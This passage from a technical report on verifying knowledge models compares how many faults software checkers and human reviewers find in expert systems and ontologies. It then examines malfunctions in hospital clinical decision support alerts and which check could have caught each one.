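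| Ontology reasoner | Axioms that say what excludes what | No emergency-only runway can exist |
| OOPS! | Only the ontology | Missing explanations and exclusions |
| SHACL | Conditions on the data, with figures from the manual | Missing reports; recommended airports that are closed or have short runways |
| Generated tests | The right answers | The wrong length in R1, if a test falls between the two figures |

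### The Savoie study

The best evidence on how many faults such tools find comes from an experiment at the University of Savoie in France, which Preece, Talbot and Vignollet published in 1997. They used GIBUS, a system built for the European Space Agency to monitor satellite batteries and advise their operators. Its 207 rules detect problems such as short circuits and excessive discharge, which in extreme cases can destroy the satellite.

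Different people independently planted about 25 faults in each of three copies of GIBUS, without considering what the tools could detect. The team then ran three tools on each copy: SACCO, which looks for contradictions and redundancy; a simple completeness checker; and SYCOJET. The completeness checker looked only at where each item appeared. For instance, an item meant to be an input should appear in conditions and never in conclusions.

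| Tool | Version 1 (26 faults) | Version 2 (26 faults) | Version 3 (25 faults) | Found by this tool alone | People's time per version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SACCO | 9 | 11 | 10 | 8 | 2 hours |
| Completeness checker | 7 | 11 | 8 | 13 | 4 hours |
| Generated tests | 8 | 9 | 8 | 10 | 2 days |
| All three together | 16 | 22 | 17 | – | – |

Together, the tools pointed to 55 of the 77 faults (71%), and to more than 61% of the faults in every version. Individually, their lowest rates in any version were 35% for SACCO, 31% for testing and 27% for the completeness checker. The completeness checker ran in about a second, yet leaving it out would have meant missing 13 faults, more than leaving out any other tool. It was particularly good at detecting deleted rules.

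The tools overlapped more than later accounts suggest. Preece, summarising the study in his survey, writes that fewer than 29% of the detected faults were found by more than one tool. In the original tables, the figure is 24 out of 55, or 44%. He also gives 27% as the lowest rate for testing, but the original figure is 31%. There is still reason to use all three tools, because 31 of the 55 faults were found by only one of them.

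Results varied greatly with the type of fault.

| Type of fault | Planted | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object or class | 13 | 13 |
| Wrong value in words, not numbers | 14 | 13 |
| Wrong attribute | 12 | 10 |
| Deleted rule | 6 | 5 |
| Missing, extra or wrong condition | 13 | 8 |
| Typing or pasting slip | 7 | 4 |
| Missing, extra or wrong conclusion | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong number | 10 | 1 |

The wrong runway length in R1 belongs in the last row. Neither SACCO nor the completeness checker could detect a wrong number, and SYCOJET used random values instead of testing boundaries. The tools found 10% of the wrong numbers and 81% of the other types of fault, so the overall score depends heavily on the mix of planted faults. If half had been wrong numbers, the same rates would have given a total of about 45%.

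Having a correct copy of GIBUS probably made the tools look more useful than they would be on a real project. The copy supplied the right answer to every test and showed the team which anomalies were harmless. People on a real project would have no such copy, so they would have to investigate every anomaly, and the study provides no estimate of how many would be false alarms. On the other hand, the tests exercised at most 46% of the rules, and better tests might have found more faults. More tests did not always help, since in version 1 a set of 38 tests found fewer faults than a set of 29.

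The times in the table also leave out learning the tools and getting experts to say which conclusions exclude each other. In an earlier project, engineers had interviewed two battery experts for about four hours each time but learned little that SACCO could use, because GIBUS had been finished too long before for the experts to remember the details. Preece and colleagues therefore mainly used the SACCO checks that needed little knowledge of batteries. A team that wants this knowledge should ask for it while the experts are still helping to build the model.

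### The Minnesota study

An earlier experiment at the University of Minnesota gave almost the opposite result. In 1992 Kirani, Zualkernan and Tsai, in *Comparative evaluation of expert system testing methods*, compared tests against automatic checks on MAPS, a 41-rule system that diagnoses problems in chip manufacturing. Tsai, Vishnuvajjala and Zhang (1997), in *Verification and Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, explain that the team introduced faults one at a time at different stages of development to see which methods would expose them. Preece reports the percentage of faults each method found.

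| Method | Specification faults | Design faults | Implementation faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check for anomalies | 38% | 27% | 19% |
| Tests based on the structure of the rules | 54% | 68% | 74% |
| Tests based on the required functions | 75% | 92% | 62% |

Testing did best at every stage, but there are good reasons to doubt it would do as well on a larger system. MAPS had only 41 rules, so testers could try every case. GIBUS was too large for that, and some systems were far bigger. XCON, which configured computers, grew from 200 rules in 1979 to 17,000 in 1989. The Minnesota checker was very basic. It compared rules only in pairs, so it would have missed the adviser's conflict if it worked like CHECK. The testers wrote their tests by hand, which is laborious. Zualkernan, one of the experimenters, wrote with Lin a year later that test cases for expert systems are very expensive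 to generate and evaluate.

The poor score for automatic checks probably reflects that particular checker more than automatic checks in general. Likewise, the 92% for function-based tests on design faults comes from only one small, well-understood system. According to the two studies, testing finds faults that logical checks miss, and a safety-relevant model needs both.

### What has changed since the 1990s

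Computing time is much less of an obstacle. SYCOJET took 19.5 hours to prepare for its tests of GIBUS and another 17.5 hours to generate the largest test set. *An Ontology for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) reports that the reasoner HermiT took about four seconds to confirm that an ontology was consistent, that every class could have members and that the class hierarchy had no unexpected links. People still have to decide which links are unexpected. Large models can still be slow, as the Thales cockpit assistant showed.

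Standard languages have also made the tools easier to reuse. In the 1990s a checker often worked with only one expert-system product, whereas ontology developers can now combine several free tools. The ceramics ontology has 1,172 SHACL shapes, and its developers report no violations. Some teams run the same tools on machine-written knowledge. *OntoExtend* (2026) describes using OOPS! to check ontology fragments from language models and finding only a few minor pitfalls. This result is reassuring about structure, but *WiseOWL* (2026) cautions that the rules in OOPS! may miss conceptual errors specific to a field.

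The newest work, *Ontological Knowledge Blocks* (Sharma and Kunkel, 2026), turns written obligations into checks that run while a system operates. Its prototype is built around an AI system that allocates computing time among research groups. A person writes each obligation as a structured record, and compliance engineers approve it. A compiler then converts the record into a SHACL shape, and the same record always produces the same shape. The AI system produces a small graph of evidence with each decision, and the software checks the graph against the shapes.

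One shape compares two groups' shares, a and b, and reports a violation if |a − b| / max(a, b) exceeds a threshold. If one group gets 100 hours and the other gets 60, the result is 0.4, which exceeds a threshold of 0.3 but not one of 0.5. People decide whether this is a sensible measure of fairness and what the threshold should be.

Sharma and Kunkel ran 24 checks, and the median time for each set of rules was between about 15 and 61 milliseconds, which would be fast enough for many advisory systems. But they wrote the test cases by hand and used only one application. They also warn of shapes that silently fail to match the data. If a shape applies to "aerodromes" and the data contains only "airports", the software checks nothing and reports no violations. To guard against this, a team can add a deliberately bad record to a test copy of the data, such as a recommended airport that is closed,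 and confirm that the software reports it.

None of these recent projects repeated the Savoie experiment with modern tools. Their developers report what the tools flagged in finished ontologies, which does not show how many planted faults the tools would have missed. The 71% figure from 1997 is therefore still the most useful one, despite its limits.

### What reviewers can stop looking for

Software can check for duplicate rules, misspelt names, loops, unsatisfiable concepts, and missing citations or definitions, so reviewers no longer need to look for them. It can also search for contradictions and unanswered cases once people have declared the exclusions and the possible inputs.

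Reviewers still have to judge the findings and log a reason for each one they dismiss. Otherwise the next reviewers will investigate dismissed findings again or, worse, get used to ignoring the list.

Reviewers should read the declarations as carefully as the rules, and ask the domain experts what is missing. A missing exclusion can hide a conflict, and a wrong one can make the software treat a real situation as impossible. For example, if somebody declared that a closed airport never has weather above minima, the chain check would stop reporting the conflict between R2 and R3.

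Numbers need the most human attention because the Savoie tools found one wrong number in ten. Someone has to compare each figure with its source at least once. If that person also records the source's figure in a separate check, software can repeat the comparison after every change to the rules. It won't detect a new edition of the manual, however.

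## How many faults do human reviewers find?

Even with software, people have to find wrong numbers and judge every anomaly, so the number of faults they miss matters a lot. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in the American nuclear industry, in which trained reviewers working without software seem to have found only about a third of the faults.

### The SAIC experiment

*Guidelines for the verification and validation of expert system software* (Miller, Hayes and Mirsky, 1995) describes a three-day experiment with 20 participants. Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), an engineering contractor, ran it for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Electric Power Research Institute. The participants came from three nuclear utilities, the Commission's training centre, the University of Maryland, the contractor EG&G Idaho and SAIC.

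The participants reviewed two real expert systems, one that tracked emergency operating procedures at a boiling water reactor and one that assessed safety at a pressurised water reactor. *Verification of EPRI's nuclear power plant Emergency Operating Procedure Tracking System (EOPTS)* describes a tracker like the first, which reads the plant's status, suggests which emergency procedures seem appropriate and tracks the steps. A wrong rule in such a program could send operators to the wrong procedure during an emergency.

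Before the reviews, the experimenters planted faults in both systems. Ten people reviewed each system, and each person learned four review methods and used them one after another. In some methods, reviewers started from the requirements and traced them to elements of the knowledge base. In the airport adviser, for example, a reviewer would take the requirement "never recommend a closed airport" and look for every relevant rule. This search leads to R3 and should also lead to R2. In other methods, reviewers went straight to the rules and looked for particular kinds of error.

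Half the people on each system used only the best manual version of each method. The other half also received results from checking software. Preece and colleagues identify the tools as VERITE, an extended version of the anomaly checker COVER, and MetaCheck, a simulation of a more advanced VERITE.

| Measure | Reviewers without tool results | Reviewers with tool results |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | Roughly a third (inferred) | 59% with VERITE, 69% with MetaCheck |
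| False alarms | The baseline | Half as many |
| Time | The baseline | 18% less |

The "third" is an inference from Preece's statement that groups with a tool found almost twice as many faults as groups without one. Half of 59% is about 30% and half of 69% is about 35%, but the estimates should be slightly higher because the ratio is a little under two. The inference assumes that the ratio and the percentages cover the same people and faults.

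The combined effect is larger than any one row of the table suggests. Finding nearly twice as many faults in 82% of the time means finding them almost 2.4 times as fast. The log also becomes more trustworthy. If reviewers without a tool logged ten real faults and ten false alarms, reviewers with one would log nearly 20 real faults and five false alarms, and someone following up the entries would waste one visit in five instead of one in two. (The tens are invented, but the ratios are Preece's.)

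### How far to trust the SAIC figures

Each group had only five people, so one reviewer who finds 80% of the faults instead of 30% raises the average by ten points, which is the whole difference between VERITE and MetaCheck. The difference between working with and without a tool is around 30 points, which is too large for a single reviewer to have caused. Miller and colleagues report that the four groups had similar experience in nuclear engineering and software, and that the tools brought a significant improvement in detection, false alarms and time.

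The order of the methods is a bigger problem for judging which method is best. By the fourth method, participants had already spent much of the three days with the same system. Unless the order varied from person to person, a later method's results are raised by what participants learned earlier, or lowered by their tiredness. The order matters less for the comparison between people with and without tools, since both groups used four methods in sequence.

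MetaCheck's 69% needs separate treatment because nobody had built MetaCheck. Reviewers received the results that such a tool might produce if it had extra engineering information about the two systems. The figure therefore measures how well people can review with a very good list of suspicious places. It does not show whether software could have produced that list in 1993, or what supplying the engineering information would have required.

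The participants also had only three days to learn and use four methods, which left well under a day for each. A team that spent a week on one system might find more than a third of the faults unaided. However, the participants were trained, knew they were in an experiment and had no other work to do, and many project reviews are done under less favourable conditions.

Reviewers of software designs have done better in some experiments. In Sabaliauskaite and colleagues' study of design diagrams, they found roughly 70% of the planted faults. That study used a different kind of document and different faults, so its result is at most a rough indication of what people can achieve when the material suits them.

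### Is inspection the least reliable technique?

In 2001 Preece called inspection the most common way to check a knowledge-based system and "arguably" the least reliable. He meant proofreading by a domain expert, not formal inspection.

The claim about use rests on a 1991 survey of business-system developers. But the survey volume of *Guidelines for the verification and validation of expert system software*, from the same period, reports that when anyone checked an expert system at all, it was almost always by unsystematic testing after the system was complete. SAIC's staff based this finding on telephone interviews with developers, site visits and a literature search. However, in the aerospace survey by Kelley and colleagues, also from that period, most respondents had a domain expert check the knowledge base.

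These findings can all be true, because a developer asked about techniques may well count an afternoon the expert spent looking through the rules, while somebody looking for planned verification would not. The safest reading is that informal checking of both kinds was common and systematic checking was rare. All of these surveys are more than 30 years old, so they are weak evidence of how people who build ontologies and knowledge graphs work now.

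The claim that inspection is the "least reliable" technique is harder to defend. Preece says the SAIC study confirmed that manual inspection is unreliable, and a detection rate of about a third is certainly poor. But the study compared inspection with and without tools and included no testing, so it cannot show that inspection is less reliable than the other techniques.

Figures from other experiments don't settle the ranking either. Unaided people in the SAIC study apparently did about as well as a single logic checker in the Minnesota and Savoie studies. The hand-written tests in Minnesota did better, but only on a very small system. Preece considers it almost impossible to combine the studies, because the systems, tools and planted faults all differed.

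An average rate also hides whether reviewers had the source manual, which matters most for planning a review. A reviewer can see a wrong runway length at once with the manual open, but is no better off than a logic checker without it. Preece's term "proofreading" covers both kinds of review. He still regards inspection as the minimum for every project, and finds every technique worth using.

### More reviewers, and why they should not vote

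How much it helps to add reviewers depends on how the team combines their findings. Suppose each reviewer has a one-in-three chance of finding any given fault, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n reviewers finds it is 1 − (2/3)ⁿ, so this is the team's chance of catching the fault if it accepts everything the reviewers report. The chance is much lower if the team accepts only the faults that most reviewers report.

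| Reviewers | At least one finds the fault | A majority finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 70% | 26% |
| 5 | 87% | 21% |

Under majority voting, adding reviewers makes the review worse, because most people miss most faults and a real fault usually doesn't get a majority. A team should therefore log everything that anyone reports and judge each entry on the evidence.

Adding reviewers also produces more false alarms. If each of five reviewers wrongly objects to 2% of 300 sound rules, the log will contain about 29 false alarms, compared with six from one reviewer. Someone has to investigate each one, which makes the SAIC result that good tool output halved the number of false alarms more valuable.

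The 87% is also optimistic, because some faults are harder to find than others. Suppose that half the faults are easy enough that each reviewer finds two-thirds of them, and the other half can't be found without a document that no reviewer has. The average reviewer still finds a third of all the faults, but three reviewers together find 48% instead of 70%, and adding more reviewers can't raise the total above 50%.

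### Crowds and experts

Some ontology developers pay large numbers of people online to check small pieces of a model. Iyer (2021) reviews several such projects in *A framework for syntactic and semantic quality evaluation of ontologies*. Hanika and colleagues built an add-on for the ontology editor Protégé that lets a crowd validate classes, subclasses, properties and individual instances. Pittet and colleagues asked people to propose changes where something was missing, surplus or wrong. Zhang and colleagues collected written comments and references and used them to make the final decisions. Iyer points out that demanding tasks like these become expensive as the ontology or the crowd grows.

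Voting makes more sense here than in an ordinary review, because each person has to answer a specific question, such as "Is every airport a public building?", and cannot overlook it. If five people each have a 70% chance of answering correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. But Iyer calls majority voting debatable as a quality control. Voting can also reinforce common mistakes. If each person has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority of five is right just 32% of the time.

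Adding one expert to a group of weak reviewers does not make a majority vote reliable. If an expert who is right 95% of the time votes with four people who are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right about 51% of the time, far less often than the expert alone. Iyer proposes assessing each person's expertise on a continuous scale, and considers filters that remove spammers insufficient when many people know something about the subject and few are experts.

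*Swift Linked Data Miner* (2017) describes such a filter. A crowd judged candidate axioms that software had extracted from data on the web. Each set of questions included a test question whose answer the experimenters already knew. Anyone who got it wrong lost the payment for that set, and the experimenters discarded their other answers in it. For test questions with the answer "yes", the experimenters used a reasoner to pick axioms that already followed from the ontology. For some of those with the answer "no", they put "not" in front of a true statement, producing sentences such as "Not every software is software".

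This filter catches some of the people who click without reading, but anyone who guesses between "yes" and "no" still passes half the time. If guessers produce 20% of the sets and everyone else always passes, about 11% of the sets that pass will still be guesswork.

The filter is also a poor test of knowledge. A reviewer who knows nothing about software can reject that sentence by reading it carefully, while one who knows the subject could misread the wording and have a set of good answers thrown away. For a safety-relevant model, the known-answer questions should require the same knowledge as the real ones. For example, the organisers could ask a pilot reviewing the adviser to check a runway length they have already confirmed in the manual. The questions should also avoid stacked negatives. "Can the adviser ever recommend a closed airport?" is much easier to answer correctly than "Is it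 false that no closed airport is recommended?"

Some newer studies of crowdsourcing simulate the crowd. *Crowd-OM* (2026) uses 100 simulated annotators and 45 datasets to test a system in which a crowd validates matches between ontologies, for example whether "aerodrome" in one means the same as "airport" in another. Simulation is a reasonable way to test how the system performs with too few experts or too many mistakes, but the experimenters choose how accurate the annotators are, so the results are not evidence of how accurately people check ontologies.

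### When two reviewers agree

Projects often report how far their reviewers agreed, and the figure usually makes the agreement look stronger than it was. Suppose two reviewers independently read 100 rules. One marks 12 as faulty and the other marks 10, with 6 rules on both lists. They agree on 90% of the rules, because both marked those 6 and neither marked 84 others. But they disagree on 10 of the 16 rules that at least one of them marked.

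Most of the agreement comes from the fact that most rules are sound. The kappa statistic corrects for this. Preece, in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, gives it as a way to compare an expert system's answers with a human expert's, and it works just as well for two reviewers:

κ = (pₒ − p_c) / (1 − p_c)

Here pₒ is the proportion of cases on which the reviewers agree, and p_c is the proportion on which they would agree by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If the two reviewers had each marked the same number of rules faulty, but at random, both would have marked a rule faulty 0.12 × 0.10 = 1.2% of the time and sound 0.88 × 0.90 = 79.2% of the time. So p_c is 0.804, and κ is (0.90 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804), or about 0.49. This puts their agreement about halfway between chance and perfect, which is a fairer description than the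 raw 90%.

A low κ may result from careless reviewers, vague instructions, or a pilot and a knowledge engineer looking for different things, which is why the team invited both. The list of disputed rules is therefore more useful than κ.

A high κ doesn't prove accuracy either, because reviewers can make the same mistake. Preece similarly argues that because all humans are fallible, an expert's opinion, or even the consensus of a group, may be a poor standard of correctness.

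### Estimating how many faults remain

SAIC could report percentages because its experimenters had planted the faults and knew how many there were. On a real project, nobody knows the total. Preece mentions a study at the research institute SRI in which Rushby and Crow examined a 100-rule aerospace system and found real faults. This was surely more useful to the system's owners than finding planted ones, but it gave no firm measure of how well the methods had worked.

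Two independent reviewers can partly overcome this problem with capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate animal populations. The biologists catch some fish, mark them, put them back and catch a second batch. If half of the second batch are marked, the first catch was probably about half the fish in the lake.

The reviewers who found 12 and 10 faults, with six in common, can do the same, provided that each marked rule contains one real fault. The second reviewer found six of the first reviewer's 12 faults, or 50%. If the second reviewer is equally good at finding the rest, those 10 faults are 50% of all the faults there are, and the total is 20. In general, if the reviewers find n₁ and n₂ faults with m in common:

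m / n₁ ≈ n₂ / N, so N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

The two reviewers found 12 and 10 faults, 6 of them in common, so together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different faults. The estimated total is 20, which leaves an estimated four unfound. The first reviewer found 6 of the second's 10 faults, or 60%, and the second found 6 of the first's 12, or 50%. The share of faults that both miss should therefore be 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, which is also four of the 20.

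The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The reviewers work separately and do not see each other's findings.
- The model stays the same until both have finished.
- Every logged fault is real.
- The team can tell when two entries describe the same fault.
- A fault that one reviewer finds is no easier or harder for the other reviewer than any other fault.

Mistakes in the log can shift the estimate noticeably. If two of the first reviewer's 12 faults are false alarms that the second reviewer did not report, the estimated total falls from 20 to about 17. If the two reviewers described one shared fault so differently that the moderator logged it twice, m falls to five and the estimate rises to 24. The moderator should remove false alarms and merge duplicates before calculating the estimate.

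Chance matters just as much with numbers this small. If the two lists had shared one more or one fewer fault, the result would have been considerably different.

| Faults in common | Different faults found | Estimated total | Estimated remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 15 | 17 | 2 |
| 6 | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| 5 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

A standard correction for small samples, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, gives an estimated total of 19.4 faults, with the usual approximate 95% range being about 14 to 25. The team has already found 16 faults, so between zero and about nine may remain.

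The method is least reliable when reviewers miss most of the faults, which is when a team most needs it. If there are 18 faults and each reviewer finds only a third of them, as in the SAIC experiment, two reviewers would be expected to list six faults each, with two in common. Three in common would give an estimate of 12, and one would give 36. With none in common, the formula divides by zero, which in practice means the review has hardly begun.

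### Shared blind spots

The last assumption in the list is the one that reviewers of knowledge models are most likely to break. Suppose the model has 30 faults. Twenty are visible to anyone who reads the rules attentively, and the two reviewers find 60% and 50% of those. The other ten are wrong numbers, which the reviewers can't detect because neither has the manual. The first reviewer will find 12 faults and the second will find 10, with six in common, as before. The formula still gives a total of 20, which implies that four faults remain, but the actual number is 14, including all ten wrong numbers.

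The formula underestimates the number of faults when reviewers find the same ones easy to spot. Let p be the first reviewer's chance of finding a particular fault and q the second reviewer's. The expected overlap is N times the average of p × q. The formula replaces that average with the average of p times the average of q, which is correct only if p and q are uncorrelated. If both tend to be high for the same faults, the overlap m is larger than it would be for uncorrelated reviewers, and dividing by a larger m gives a lower estimate. Here the average p is 12/30 and the average q is 10/30, so uncorrelated reviewers would be expected to share 30 × 12/30 × 10/30 = 4 faults, but these two share 6.

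Similar training, a common checklist, the same edition of a document or a conversation over lunch can all produce this effect. A low estimate from two people with the same background therefore offers little reassurance.

Reviewers with different jobs produce the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. Suppose there are ten faults of content and ten of logic. The pilot finds eight content faults and two logic faults, and the knowledge engineer finds two and eight. Each finds ten faults, but on average only about three are the same, so the formula estimates a total of about 31 instead of 20. This happens whenever a team divides the checklist by role, as it probably should. To get an estimate as well, the team can have two people answer every checklist question about a random sample of rules, with all the sources available to both.

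### Planting faults to find the blind spots

Seeding a system with known faults makes it possible to measure detection without comparing reviewers with each other. Preece describes an example from ONCOCIN, a program that advised doctors on cancer treatment. The experimenters planted ten errors of types that a domain expert thought likely, then ran test cases from a generator called ScriptGen. The tests exposed five of the errors. The misses showed which types of error the generator was bad at finding, including redundancy.

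Planting faults in a model is one way to estimate how many real faults a review misses. For example, someone outside the review plants ten faults in a clearly marked copy of the model, and the reviewers find six of them along with nine real faults. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers also found about 60% of the real faults. The model would then have had about 15 real faults, of which about six remain unfound.

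The results are worth sorting by type of fault before anyone relies on that figure. If the reviewers found all five planted wrong words but only one of the five planted wrong numbers, the real faults they missed are probably mostly wrong numbers too, and the next hour is best spent checking numbers against the manual. Comparing two reviewers' lists would not reveal this weakness if both reviewers had it.

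The estimate of remaining faults is reliable only if the planted faults resemble the real ones. If they are easier to find, the reviewers seem better than they are and the estimate is too low. Preece wanted experimenters to base planted faults on errors from actual projects, but found that reliable information was hard to find, partly because "knowledge engineers do not wish to advertise failures". A project can at least start by planting the kinds of fault that its own earlier reviews recorded.

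## What has gone wrong in knowledge models already in use?

Preece had trouble finding records of real faults to plant in experiments, but hospitals have since published dozens of such records. The faults arose in clinical decision support systems, whose rules check a patient's electronic record and alert clinicians about drugs, tests and doses. Many of the rules were correct when they went into use but stopped working later.

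### How a clinical rule works and who maintains it

Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats, can disturb the thyroid gland. A rule at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston triggers an alert suggesting a thyroid test if a patient has taken the drug for at least a year and has not had a thyroid test in the past year.

The rule identifies the drug by a code number, so it depends on people who may never see the rule. Knowledge engineers write and edit the rule, but the pharmacy often controls the drug codes and the laboratory controls the test codes. Other staff or an outside company maintain the record software that runs the rule. Many rules also use a value set, a named list of codes (for example, "beta-blockers") that several rules may share.

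### Four malfunctions at one hospital

*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) investigates four cases at Brigham and Women's in which alerts did not work as designed or expected. The researchers estimated how many alerts should have appeared by fitting a trend to the normal periods, allowing for weekends and growth over time.

| Alert | Cause | Duration | How it came to light | Estimated effect |
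|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | Changed drug code | Over 3 years | A demonstration | 9,774 alerts missing |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Accidental edit | 850 days | A graph of past alerts | 176,708 alerts missing |
| All reminders | Software upgrade | A few days | Users' reports | 859,182 extra alerts |
| Aspirin or similar drugs for heart patients | Failure of an outside service | 19 days | Users' reports | 69,592 extra alerts |

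In November 2009 the hospital's code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert rule to match. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so their alerts continued. New patients had to take the drug for a year before the rule applied to them, so at first the fault had no visible effect. Alerts then declined slowly as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug. In February 2013 one of the investigators tried to demonstrate the alert, and it did not appear for several test patients. The hospital fixed the rule the next day.

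The team then graphed the history of all 201 active alerts and noticed that the lead-test alert had stopped in 2009 and resumed in 2011. Someone had added conditions on the child's sex and smoking status without specifying any values. The software treated both conditions as false, so the rule could never apply. The engineers' manually updated change log recorded neither the edit nor its removal, and the automatic log was defective. The team had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened. They suspect that an engineer opened the wrong rule.

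The upgrade included a small code cleanup that was not supposed to affect reminders. Afterwards, although the rules had not changed, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy contained suggestions for mammograms, Pap smears and cholesterol tests.

The fourth rule suggests an antiplatelet drug, such as aspirin, for patients with coronary artery disease who are not already taking one. It relied on an outside service to identify these drugs. After a server restart, the service began reporting that no drug was an antiplatelet, so the alert appeared for every patient with the disease. The airport adviser could fail similarly if it relied on an outside list of closed airports. If the list came back empty, R3 would never apply and R2 would recommend closed airports.

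Users quickly reported both floods of alerts, but neither of the missing alerts was discovered through a user's report. Busy clinicians are unlikely to notice when an alert fails to appear.

The table overstates how many patients the faults affected, because the same alert can appear several times for one patient. It also does not measure harm, since the Brigham study counted alerts rather than injuries. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, a legal analysis, says that serious clinical lapses linked to decision support have harmed some patients.

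### How common malfunctions are

Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, the physicians responsible for hospitals' information systems. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction, and 19 experienced them at least once a year. The most common causes were software upgrades and changes to codes or data fields, each reported by 18 respondents. Twenty-four respondents had learned of malfunctions from users' reports, and nine from ongoing tests. Eighteen had little or no confidence that their procedures would stop every malfunction before it reached users.

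The survey shows that the problem occurred at more than one hospital, but 93% is a poor estimate of the share of hospitals that have it. The respondents were volunteers from a professional mailing list, and people with a malfunction to report may have been more likely to answer.

Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, provide a more useful rate. They examined five years of data on 226 alerts at Oregon Health and Science University and found 21 suspicious patterns. Four were malfunctions, eight had innocent explanations and nine remained unexplained. Neither users nor analysts had previously identified any of the four:

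- An alert about the blood thinner enoxaparin depended on a dummy entry in the drug list. The pharmacy put the real entry in a new list, and the alert almost stopped.
- Staff switched off an alert about flu vaccination after each flu season and twice failed to switch it back on.
- An alert about missing height measurements, which doctors need for calculating chemotherapy doses, applied only to a department that no longer existed in the system.
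- An edit to an alert about heart drugs should have made it appear less often, but the number of alerts at least doubled. Nobody could explain why.

Four malfunctions in 8,300 alert-months (an alert-month is one alert in use for one month) would mean about one a year at a hospital with 200 alerts. If the nine unexplained patterns were also malfunctions, the rate would be nearly four a year. Even that could be too low, because the method detects unusual changes in the number of alerts and could miss a rule that has been wrong since its first day but produces a steady number.

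### Sorting 68 malfunctions by what could have caught them

The largest collection of cases is in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, by Wright, Ai and colleagues. They gathered cases through 92 interviews at five organisations, an online survey, and analyses of alert histories and of the comments clinicians leave when they dismiss an alert. After excluding unclear or unrelated cases, they had 68 from 14 sites. In 33 cases the alert appeared when it should not have, and in 18 it did not appear when it should have. In most of the others, the alert had the wrong text or suggested the wrong action.

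Wright and colleagues classified the cases by cause. The table below regroups those causes by the earliest check that could reasonably have caught them. The regrouping is this report's analysis, not a finding of the study.

| Earliest useful check | Causes and number of cases | Total | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before release | Rule built incorrectly (14); rule designed incorrectly (11); text that does not match the rule (3) | 28 | The fault is already visible in the design, the rule or the text |
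| Review of a later change | New code or term (10); defect in the record software (10); faulty transfer between computer systems (7); changed values or units (6); edit to a shared component (1) | 34 | A known event creates or exposes the fault, so staff can check the affected rules then |
| Monitoring in use | Failure of an outside service (4); rule wrongly on or off (2) | 6 | There may be no planned change to review |

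By this count, even a perfect review before release would not have prevented 40 of the 68 malfunctions. But the middle group depends on a broad definition of "review". Software defects and faulty transfers often leave the approved rules unchanged, so reviewers would have to run test cases on the live system as well as read the rules. Moving the ten software defects to the last group changes the totals to 28, 24 and 16.

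Reviewers also might have missed many of the faults they could have caught. Unaided reviewers in the SAIC experiment apparently found only a third of the faults. At that rate, reviewers would have caught about nine of the 28 faults in the first group. The collection can't provide a real detection rate, because it leaves out most faults that hospitals corrected before release.

Newer studies suggest that faults in the first group are still common. *Applying an Empirical Taxonomy to Alert Malfunctions in a Pragmatic Trial* (2025) describes eight malfunctions in one alert for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure. Errors in designing and building the alert were the most common causes, even though researchers were developing and monitoring it for a clinical trial. The researchers traced the causes mainly through clinicians' feedback and patients' charts.

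Wright and colleagues' study of medication routes shows how hard such errors can be to see. Several hospitals had alerts suggesting beta-blockers for heart patients, but the alerts' value sets included timolol eye drops, which treat glaucoma. The alerts therefore did not appear for heart patients who used the eye drops and took no other beta-blocker. Another alert used a list of drugs for quitting smoking that included varenicline in any form. When a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes went on sale, the software automatically added it to the list, and the alert stopped appearing for smokers who used the spray. One of the investigators found the error after seeing an advertisement for the spray on Facebook.

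At the Mayo Clinic, Al Wahsh and colleagues looked at about 1,500 alerts that interrupt clinicians' work and found that 11 accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Nurses overrode one alert about suicidal thoughts 98% of the time. It relied on diagnoses such as depression in the patient's long-term problem list, not on the reason for admission. Al Wahsh and colleagues count any undesired output as a malfunction, even when the alert works as designed, so their figures are not comparable with Kassakian and colleagues' four.

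The next table applies the same analysis to individual cases.

| Case | Earliest useful check | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Chlamydia test alert with the wrong age, such as 10 instead of 16 | Before release | The specification had the right age, so comparing the two would reveal the error |
| Beta-blocker list with eye drops | Before release | A pharmacist who read the whole list would probably object |
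| Alert about suicidal thoughts | Before release | Nurses could have tried it on typical patients with a history of depression |
| Amiodarone | Later change | The rule was right until the code changed; a search for code 40 would have found it |
| Lead test | Later change | A comparison of the two versions would show two conditions with no values |
| Flood of reminders | Later change | Running the upgraded software on a test record for a healthy baby would expose it |
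| Enoxaparin | Later change | The pharmacy could have searched for rules that used the dummy entry |
| Missing height | Later change | Closing the department was a reason to look for rules that named it |
| Heart drugs in Oregon | Later change | Rerunning old cases might have revealed the unexpected increase |
| Varenicline | Later change | The spray was new, and its arrival was a reason to check the list |
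| Antiplatelet drugs | Monitoring | The service failed after a restart, with no change to the rule |
| Flu vaccine | Monitoring | The fault was that nobody made the change |
| Mayo Clinic isolation alert | Monitoring | The alert had not changed, and few people would have connected it with the end of universal masking |

Some of these judgements are close. Before release, reviewers of the antiplatelet rule could have asked what it would do if the service returned an empty answer. They could not have prevented the service from failing, but they could have made the rule report an error instead of classifying every patient as untreated. Reviewers could also have limited the varenicline list to forms that help people quit smoking, even before another form existed. Nurses might have objected to the Mayo alert when the clinic first extended it to them, because it was originally for infection-control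 administrators and many nurses considered it outside their job.

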